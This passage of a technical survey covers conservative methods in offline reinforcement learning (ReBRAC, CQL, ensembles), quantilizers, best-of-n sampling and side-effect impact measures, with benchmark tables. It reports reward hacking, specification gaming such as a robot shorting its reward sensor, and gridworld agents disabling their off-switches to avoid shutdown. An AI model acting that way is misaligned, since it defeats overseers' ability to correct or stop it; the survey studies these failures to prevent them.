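This is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero only when the two policies agree. For the anchored policy in the example, it is about 2.3, while the KL divergence is only 0.32 nats, because the chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to a large density ratio on a single action. Buckman and colleagues counted CQL among the anchored methods they expected to become obsolete. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that a neural network trained with CQL may behave differently from one that applies the formula directly.

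### Scores and computing costs

In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) compared most of these methods in a single code library, to which they later added ReBRAC. On D4RL's scale, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives the final policy's score, averaged over four training runs. The first two rows average the published scores for individual datasets.

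| | Imitation | TD3+BC | ReBRAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, varied data (3 datasets) | 29.1 | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Robot hand, expert data (4) | 112.3 | 30.9 | 124.9 | −0.4 | 27.9 | 51.3 |
| Maze2d (3) | 1.1 | 62.0 | 96.8 | 33.7 | 141.3 | 82.6 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 19.3 | 78.4 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All 30 datasets | 38.0 | 37.2 | 76.0 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
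| Number of critics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10–500 | 10–50 |
| Training steps, millions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (AntMaze: 1) | 3 (AntMaze: 1) |

The varied data in the first row record everything a robot did while learning, up to medium skill. Imitation does badly on them because it also copies the early failures, and the two methods that penalize disagreement do best. On data that are half medium and half expert performance, ReBRAC and EDAC both score about 108.

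The second row covers a simulated hand that holds a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail and moves a ball, with data from an expert policy. Imitation alone scores 112.3, and only ReBRAC improves on it. Scores also differ widely on human demonstrations of the pen task, where ReBRAC scores 103.2, imitation 71.0 and EDAC 5.1. Narrow data are easy to imitate, but they make uncertainty hard to estimate because the critics have to identify nearly every possible action as unfamiliar.

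Neither approach is consistently better on the maze tasks. In Maze2d, where a ball moves through a flat maze, SAC-N does best. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal and receives a reward only on arrival. SAC-N and EDAC never succeed there, but Tarasov and colleagues report in the ReBRAC paper that MSG, another ensemble method that penalizes uncertainty, reached top scores with 64 critics, each learning from its own targets.

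A similar pattern appears when the robot's observations are images. The ReBRAC paper also used V-D4RL, an image-based benchmark, to compare ReBRAC with Offline DV2, which penalizes disagreement among learned models. Offline DV2 did better on varied data for a walking robot, scoring 56.5 to ReBRAC's 41.6. On expert data for the same robot, ReBRAC scored 81.4 and Offline DV2 only 4.8, though plain imitation did better than both at 91.5.

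SAC-N requires a lot of computation. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it used 500 critics for 3 million steps. That is 1.5 billion critic updates, 750 times as many as a method with two critics and 1 million steps. The difference in running time is smaller because graphics processors can update many critics at once. EDAC used only 50 critics on this dataset and scored 101.7, compared with 40.8 for SAC-N.

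The comparison in CORL has some weaknesses. The same team developed ReBRAC, and it mostly used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, which some papers had tuned more thoroughly than others. CORL acknowledges that its CQL settings are not the best for the robot hand, and the ReBRAC paper cites an average of 40.3 for CQL on all twelve robot-hand datasets, compared with 1.5 in CORL. TD3+BC scores 10.4 on those datasets in CORL and 49.9 in the ReBRAC paper. Details of the code apparently contributed more to that difference than the strength of the penalty, since tuning the ReBRAC team's own version of TD3+BC raised its average in a smaller test only from 52.3 with the original settings to 53.5.

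### The sources of ReBRAC's advantage

An ablation study of ReBRAC removed its components one at a time. The full method averaged 72.2 across three groups of tasks. The average fell to 11.4 without the actor's penalty but only to 71.5 without the critic's, so nearly all of the benefit of anchoring comes from the actor's penalty.

The anchor alone does not explain ReBRAC's lead, however. TD3+BC has the same actor penalty, and with tuning it averaged only 58.3. Removing layer normalization from ReBRAC lowered the average to 38.0. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that layer normalization keeps a critic from assigning extreme values to actions outside the data. It therefore has some of the effect of a pessimistic penalty, without measuring distance or uncertainty.

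In AntMaze, ReBRAC's score fell from 75.3 to 21.0 with the usual discount factor of 0.99 and to zero without layer normalization. The discount factor matters because the reward is so distant. A reward 500 steps away retains 61% of its value at a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.7% at 0.99. Neither SAC-N nor EDAC originally used layer normalization or the higher discount factor, so their zero scores in AntMaze do not show how an uncertainty penalty would perform with both changes.

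### Keeping uncertainty estimates usable

The failures on narrow data are consistent with Levine and colleagues' 2020 judgment that policy constraints had so far worked better than pure uncertainty penalties. Later work tried to make the uncertainty estimates more reliable, and the solutions often included some form of anchoring.

In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) present PBRL, a method without an explicit anchor. They wanted to allow actions that are absent from the data but close to recorded ones, on which the critics should largely agree. They found that penalizing uncertainty only when the critics learn from recorded steps was not enough, because the critics' estimates for other actions stayed unreliable. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states. The outcomes of these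 actions are unknown, so PBRL trains each critic toward its own current estimate minus a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement. This penalty starts strong and weakens as the estimates improve.

*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches in a method called SCORE. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of five critics' estimates from the target value, and it anchors the actor to the data with a behavior-cloning penalty like that of TD3+BC. The weight of the behavior-cloning penalty declines toward zero during training, so the anchor keeps the policy near the data while the critics learn, and later the method relies mainly on the uncertainty penalty.

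Deng and colleagues tested SCORE without its anchor and, separately, without its uncertainty penalty. On Hopper data from a single medium-skilled policy, removing the anchor made the estimated uncertainty rise rapidly and then swing between enormous values. With the anchor, it rose at first and then slowly declined. Without the uncertainty penalty, training became less stable on varied Hopper data, and performance fell severely on varied data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They concluded that the anchor alone could not solve the problem.

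ReBRAC's results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. SCORE's anchor fades by design, so a version without the uncertainty penalty has little protection late in training. ReBRAC keeps its anchor throughout and adds layer normalization to its critics. However, when Deng and colleagues held the weight of SCORE's anchor constant on varied data, the policy stopped improving too early.

SCORE also needs less computation than PBRL. On the same graphics processor, 1,000 training steps took 16 to 18 seconds with SCORE, 32 to 35 with CQL and 52 to 55 with PBRL. A full run of a million steps takes about 5 hours with SCORE and 15 with PBRL. Training with three critics gave unstable results, and using more than five improved scores only a little further.

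Learned models of the environment have had similar trouble. Deng and colleagues note that a later paper by MOPO's developers found model uncertainty unreliable for complex environments and went back to a penalty like CQL's.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two ways of using the same uncertainty estimates. One subtracts them from the estimated values in the usual way. The other, called deep-SPIBB, limits how far the policy can move from the data, with a tighter limit for uncertain actions:

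Σ_a u(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_data(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used ten datasets from two simple tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a moving cart, and small samples of data from Atari games. On the pole task, where uncertainty is easier to estimate, deep-SPIBB clearly beat CQL and another method that ignores uncertainty. On Atari, it scored two to four times as high as imitation and about as high as CQL. The ordinary uncertainty penalty used the same estimates but never matched imitation there. In one Atari game, an uncertainty measure based only on how rarely the data policy takes an action worked better than an ensemble trained on states and actions together. These results support using uncertainty to decide how tightly to anchor, at least when the estimates are poor. However, deep-SPIBB works only for tasks with a limited set of separate actions, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues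 say it is unclear how to extend it to continuous actions, which most robots use.

### Tuning on the live environment

Researchers who work with D4RL usually choose the strength of each penalty by running candidate policies in the simulator. For ReBRAC, researchers tried different combinations of β₁ and β₂ in four training runs each, then trained the best combination ten more times and reported the new scores. The new runs help keep luck in the earlier ones from inflating the reported scores. But those scores are a guide only for developers who can also tune the penalties by testing policies live.

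Tarasov and colleagues measured how much ReBRAC depends on this testing. They calculated the expected score of the best policy when a developer picks a given number of settings at random and tries each one live. On the robot hand, ReBRAC's expected score rose from 44.1 with one policy to 58.6 with ten. The score for IQL, a method that never uses its critic to evaluate actions outside the data, rose only from 53.1 to 54.1. A developer who could try only one policy would therefore do better with IQL on these tasks, although published comparisons of tuned methods favor ReBRAC. In AntMaze, ReBRAC was well ahead even with one policy, scoring 67.9 to IQL's 29.8.

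Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. CORL reports the best score during training as well as the final one. In Maze2d, SAC-N leads TD3+BC by 141.3 to 62.0 when training ends, but only by 151.5 to 149.3 when each is at its best. On one Hopper dataset, SAC-N's score is 101.8 at its best and 40.8 at the end. Someone could tell when to stop by watching the robot in the simulator, but not from the dataset alone.

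Live tuning in a simulator also hides the harm that rejected settings could do in real use. A simulated robot can fall over without damage, but on a physical robot or in a hospital, each trial of a penalty that is too weak would expose people or equipment to the unfamiliar actions that the penalty should prevent. A developer can instead estimate each candidate policy's value from the dataset, but those estimates are least reliable for the policies that depart furthest from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe tuning without access to the environment as an open problem.

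When a policy can't be tested live, a very strong anchor is safer than a very strong uncertainty penalty. As the anchor's weight grows, the policy approaches imitation of the data, whose quality people often know. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a very strong uncertainty penalty instead leads the policy to whichever actions have the lowest estimated uncertainty. If that estimate is too low for a bad action, a stronger penalty can make the policy favor the action, while a weaker one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward estimate. Imitation also has errors, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect that predicting which of a few actions the data policy would take is easier than estimating uncertainty over all states and actions.

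Tuning still mattered in more recent work. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) used ReBRAC and TD3+BC to test ways of inferring rewards from expert behavior, and tuned ReBRAC's two weights separately for different reward functions. TD3+BC, which the paper describes as roughly an untuned, primitive ReBRAC, had a combined score of only 6.68 on the robot-hand tasks, even with the benchmark's true rewards. ReBRAC scored 103.5 on just one of those tasks, the pen task with human demonstrations. A penalty strength that suits one reward function may therefore not suit another, even on the same dataset.

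## Quantilizers and limited optimization

A developer can't tell how much risk remains from the weight on an anchoring penalty, which is one reason tuning usually requires live tests. With a quantilizer, the developer can judge the remaining risk from a setting called q. The quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so it never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does. Jessica Taylor devised the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Taylor's abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

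### The limit on harm

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer chooses from the best tenth of the trusted policy's behavior, as ranked by the proxy. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches 0, it converges on the highest-rated action that the trusted policy ever takes.

Write π_T(a) for the trusted policy's probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. An action inside the top fraction has Q(a) = π_T(a)/q, and an action below it has Q(a) = 0. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is at most π_T(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ π_T(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over actions gives

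Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a π_T(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy causes some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most one time in 100,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster is or which actions lead to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

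In the three-action example, if we treat the reference policy as trusted, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the bad action C 10% of the time and B the other 90%, for an average true reward of 0.13. The policy with a KL penalty took C 16% of the time and earned −0.37. The quantilizer is much further from the reference in KL divergence (2.2 nats, compared with 0.32), but it limits the density ratio on every action. If C's estimated reward were 5 instead of 2, the quantilizer would still take C 10% of the time, while the policy with the KL penalty would take it 99% of the time.

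Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's for every possible non-negative cost. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does, a cost that falls only on that action would break this limit. Every qualifying policy must therefore keep the probability of each action to at most 1/q times its probability under the trusted policy. The quantilizer does best under this cap because it gives actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with those that have the highest proxy reward, until the probabilities add up to 1.

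The theorem assumes the developer knows only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the trusted policy is acceptable. A developer who knew that only action C was dangerous could forbid C and optimize freely over the other actions.

### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses the bound to guarantee a minimum true reward. If the proxy overestimates the trusted policy's true reward by at most k on average, and never underestimates the true reward of any action, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q.

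This gives a way to choose q. Suppose one action in ten has a proxy reward of 1, the others have 0, and k = 0.01. Imitation guarantees 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but with q = 0.01 the guarantee drops to zero, because the proxy reward can't rise any further and the possible hidden cost is ten times as large. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average. For many other rewards, imitation has the best guarantee.

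The guarantee weakens if the proxy can also miss benefits. When an action's true reward can exceed its proxy reward by up to c, Carey's bound falls by a further (1/q − 1)·c, or 9c at q = 0.1. Hidden benefits elsewhere in the trusted policy's behavior can offset hidden costs in the top fraction, so a good average no longer shows that the top fraction is safe. If hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only hidden benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization. According to *When to use quantilization*, a fully general, autonomous task fits the case where both are unlimited, because ordinary actions can have very large later effects, both good and bad.

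Carey also points out that many ways of combining imitation with optimization lack this protection. When actions are continuous, a policy that settles on one exact action, as TD3+BC and ReBRAC do, gives that action a probability of 1, while the trusted policy gives it a probability of zero, so the density ratio has no limit. The worst case is far-fetched for a robot's joints, because nearly identical torques usually have nearly identical effects, but the theorem does not assume that similar actions have similar effects.

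### Plans with many steps

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each independently with probability 0.1, so it causes the disaster with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A program that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 will take all ten actions if each has the highest proxy reward at its step. Each step stays within the limit, but the probability of disaster rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.

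A program can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, ranking complete ten-step sequences and picking one from the top tenth. The limit then covers the entire sequence, and the probability of disaster is at most 10⁻⁹. To get the same protection one step at a time, the program would need a q of about 0.79 at each step, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1, and so could reject only the worst fifth of actions each time.

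Separate choices are less dangerous when the harm from each doesn't depend on the others, because the total expected harm then rises by at most a factor of 1/q. According to a comment on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers*, this bound can fail in a task like daily stock trading, where correlations between days can compound the harm.

Quantilizing whole plans yields much less reward than quantilizing each step. For example, a plan might have ten independent steps, each with a reward distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 under the trusted policy. The expected total reward is 5 with imitation, 9.5 with each step quantilized at q = 0.1, and about 6.6 with the whole plan quantilized at the same q.

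### Best-of-n sampling

Nobody can list and rank everything a language model might write, but drawing samples is easy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the n samples, which has a probability of at most n times its probability in a single draw. The density ratio is therefore at most n, as it is for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the same limit on expected cost applies.

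Best-of-n is only an approximate quantilizer, because the best of n samples does not always come from the top 1/n of the distribution. It does so 65% of the time for n = 10 and about 63% of the time for large n. An exact quantilizer would get at least as much proxy reward under the same cap, by the optimality theorem.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Give each answer a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer with rank v by n·vⁿ⁻¹. Among winning answers, log v averages −1/n, so the average log ratio is

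log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 12,500, the formula gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound when a model has a finite set of possible answers. The true divergence can be far lower, and with two equally likely answers it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For rare harms, the density ratio is more informative than the KL divergence. At n = 12,500, a harmful answer that the reference model gives one time in a million could come up as often as one time in 80.

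A cap on harm does not ensure that more samples help. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward may rise steadily as the number of samples n grows, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, optimizing past a threshold distorts the model's output without raising the true reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many draws, to describe when accuracy keeps improving and when reward hacking sets in. A developer can respond by keeping n small or, as Yu and colleagues do, by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score.

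### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to programs that observe a wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They proved that if any error is possible, every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible method. Even when few states are corrupt and many are good, a program that infers the true reward from the observed one by Bayesian reasoning can settle permanently in a corrupt state.

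Their quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. At most f/(1 − δ) of the passing states are then corrupt. Even if those are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

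δ · [1 − f/(1 − δ)].

If f is the fraction of states that are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The program doesn't need to know which states are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a board with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly but still favors high values. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

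| | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A random choice among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 on average with one, two and four goals. The quantilizer came fairly close to this with two or four goals, but fell far short with one goal at the higher thresholds. All three thresholds let through the same tiles, so random choice among them does not explain the gap. The regret bound doesn't apply to this board, because most tiles have low rewards. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when a single random draw decides whether a program settles on a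 good tile or a worthless one.

Randomness alone doesn't protect an agent from corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A softmax policy nearly always ends up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. Their quantilizer draws from states, so it picks the good state half the time. A quantilizer that drew from actions would do no better than softmax. The state-based quantilizer has no trusted policy and relies instead on the assumption that corrupt states are rare among high-reward states. When an agent can't stay in one state, the method has to draw from policies that collect their rewards in different states. Everitt and colleagues consider this general version impractical because of the data, memory and computation it would need.

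### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers that did start from human behavior, in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies:

- In Mountain Car, the goal is to drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The data were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
- In Hopper, the one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer supplied 3,835 runs in about four hours.
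- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The data were 380 human games from a public collection.

Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the human runs, ranked by proxy reward, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. Carey compared them with imitation of all the runs and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

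Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

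This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the theory, since only Video Pinball meets the condition that the proxy never underestimates the true reward. The amount of data may partly explain this. At q = 0.01, about 38 runs remain to imitate in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer with access to the full distribution of human behavior, whereas these networks learned an approximation from a sample. Hopper's proxy was also fairly good within the human data, where leaning forward correlated with better performance.

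### Quantilizers and pessimism

A quantilizer is pessimistic in that it chooses the policy with the best true reward under the worst hidden cost consistent with the trusted policy's average cost. For a policy that always takes action a, that worst cost is k/π_T(a), so the penalty depends only on how rarely the trusted policy takes the action. In the three-action example, k is 0.07 and the penalties are 0.08 for A, 0.7 for B and 7 for C. An ordinary pessimistic method can use the evidence that B's estimate is accurate to within about 0.05. The quantilizer cannot, and it treats B as nearly nine times as risky as A. In this example, an uncertainty penalty earned 0.70, while no value of q earns more than imitation's 0.465.

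But if an ensemble agreed closely on the wrong value for C, with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 2.0, the pessimist would always choose C and earn −5. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would still choose C only 2% of the time and earn 0.43.

A quantilizer needs a trusted policy rather than sound uncertainty estimates, and *Embedded Agency* asks where that policy would come from. If nobody has yet done a task safely, there is no safe behavior to draw from. A pessimistic agent could still learn from unsafe behavior that includes some good actions. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a developer has better grounds for trusting the demonstrators or the uncertainty estimates.

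### The price of limited optimization

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI. Shah and colleagues do not expect quantilizers to be cost-effective, because limiting optimization this way restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly and so significantly reduces performance.

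The mathematics supports them, because the cap on the density ratio applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the trusted policy solves a hard problem one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most one time in a hundred, even with a perfect proxy. The limitation is more severe on long tasks. With 1,000 of the independent steps described earlier, imitation earns 500 on average and quantilizing whole plans with q = 0.1 earns about 516, compared with 950 for quantilizing each step. A developer could apply the strict limit only to high-stakes decisions, but would then need to know which decisions those are, and a quantilizer is appealing because it works without that knowledge.

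Shah and colleagues see more promise in limiting how far ahead an agent has an incentive to plan. In myopic training with approval feedback, a trusted overseer rewards steps that look sensible, and training ignores their later results. A coding agent then gains nothing by writing tests that will be easy to cheat on later. They acknowledge that this method also reduces performance, and that researchers had tried none of the other methods they discussed for limiting optimization in frontier systems. Their doubts about quantilizers are therefore a prediction and are not based on a measured loss in performance.

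The case for giving up some capability is strongest where overseers cannot recognize bad behavior, since a quantilizer limits harm without anyone having to detect it. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents the method as trading some capability for safety, with q set by the developer's tolerance for risk, although one commenter there expects a quantilized language model to perform too poorly in practice. The loss can also be small. In a boat-racing game, a program learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues note that circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer could probably give up about that much observed reward and choose from a large range of winning routes. Any reward a quantilizer gives up beyond a proxy's hacking threshold has no real value.

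Competitive pressure would still push developers to lower q. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as risk increases, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A developer who lowers q from 0.1 to 0.01 may see only better scores, while the upper limit on the probability of a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Ordinary testing would not reveal so small a change.

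## Impact measures and the inaction baseline

Quantilizers and KL penalties compare an agent's choices with how someone else would act. An impact measure instead compares the state of the world after the agent acts with a baseline, usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. This is also anchoring, but to an outcome, and the difference matters off-distribution. Suppose human demonstrators often stepped to the right and no vase ever stood in their way. A model trained to imitate them would probably still step right if a vase were there, and a KL penalty would do nothing to discourage it. An impact measure would penalize the step because it breaks a vase that would have stayed intact if the agent had done nothing.

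In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the agent's total reward as

r(s,a) − λ · d(s_new, s_base),

where r is the written reward, d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A suitable λ stops a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still lets it break eggs for an omelette, since the reward for the omelette is large and there is no other way to earn it.

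### Measuring lost options

Counting everything that changed would treat a moved chair like a broken one. Krakovna and colleagues instead count the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps the trip takes. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all |S| states:

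d = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max{ R(s_base; y) − R(s_new; y), 0 }.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s,a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

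r(s,a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s,∅).

In a small example, a robot stands on the middle-left square of a 3×3 room with a vase in the center. If the robot steps right, it breaks the vase. There are 17 possible states, 8 with the vase intact (the robot can be on any square except the center) and 9 with it broken. AUP has a discount factor of 0.9 and two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 per step while the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 per step while the robot is on the middle-right square.

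| | Do nothing | Step up | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| States still reachable (γ = 1) | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Attainable value, vase intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Attainable value, robot on the right | 8.1 | 7.3 | 9 |
| AUP penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The AUP penalty for stepping right is (10 + 0.9)/18.1. The 0.9 is a gain, since the robot is now closer to the right side, but AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

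### Three baselines and their failures

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to prevent other changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state, so it can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

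The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so saving it is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent can avoid these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after it collects the reward, which is known as offsetting.

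The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It penalizes each action once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. However, it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for some time after both the action and its omission, then compare the results. This can make a large difference to the penalty. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, comparing one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250.

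Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, with 20 training runs each. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the undesired behavior.

- In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and AUP scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.
- In the vase task, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, while every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline.
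- In a third task, the agent had to move a box, either into a corner or to a place from which it could be moved again. A penalty based only on whether the baseline state was still reachable scored 0 with every baseline, because both moves made it unreachable. Relative reachability and AUP did nearly as well as possible, since the corner cuts off more states.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. The researchers chose λ separately for each penalty and task, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using the score hidden from the agent. A designer who needs an impact measure would not have that score.

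### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues changed one design choice of AUP at a time. Their five tasks test whether an agent avoids wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, tampering with its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and interfering with a passing pallet. The agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, except for one version that learned without a model. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards.

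| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
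| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed the same two tasks as the AUP versions with those features. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tasks with AUP's design. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines than about whether to count states or goals.

The starting-state result for the off-switch conflicts with that of Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents left the switch alone with this baseline. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone when λ was above 1. At that strength, however, AUP agents never reach the goal, because doing so ends the episode and makes every auxiliary reward unattainable. The penalty is then λ, and the total reward, 1 − λ, is negative. Turner and colleagues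 suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting with a weak penalty and raising it, though the first λ at which the agent is useful may already be too low to prevent harm.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have at most dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, and small disturbances can spread across the board. The paper concluded that impact measures needed further research before they could work in such large, changing environments.

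Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. To create that reward, they had an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number. They used the next million steps to learn how well an agent could maximize this number, and another 3.9 million to train an agent with the AUP penalty. For comparison, they trained an agent with the same algorithm, PPO, on the written reward alone, which was for building gray patterns or removing red cells and ignored fragile green cells. The side-effect score was the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and where they would have been without the agent.

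| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
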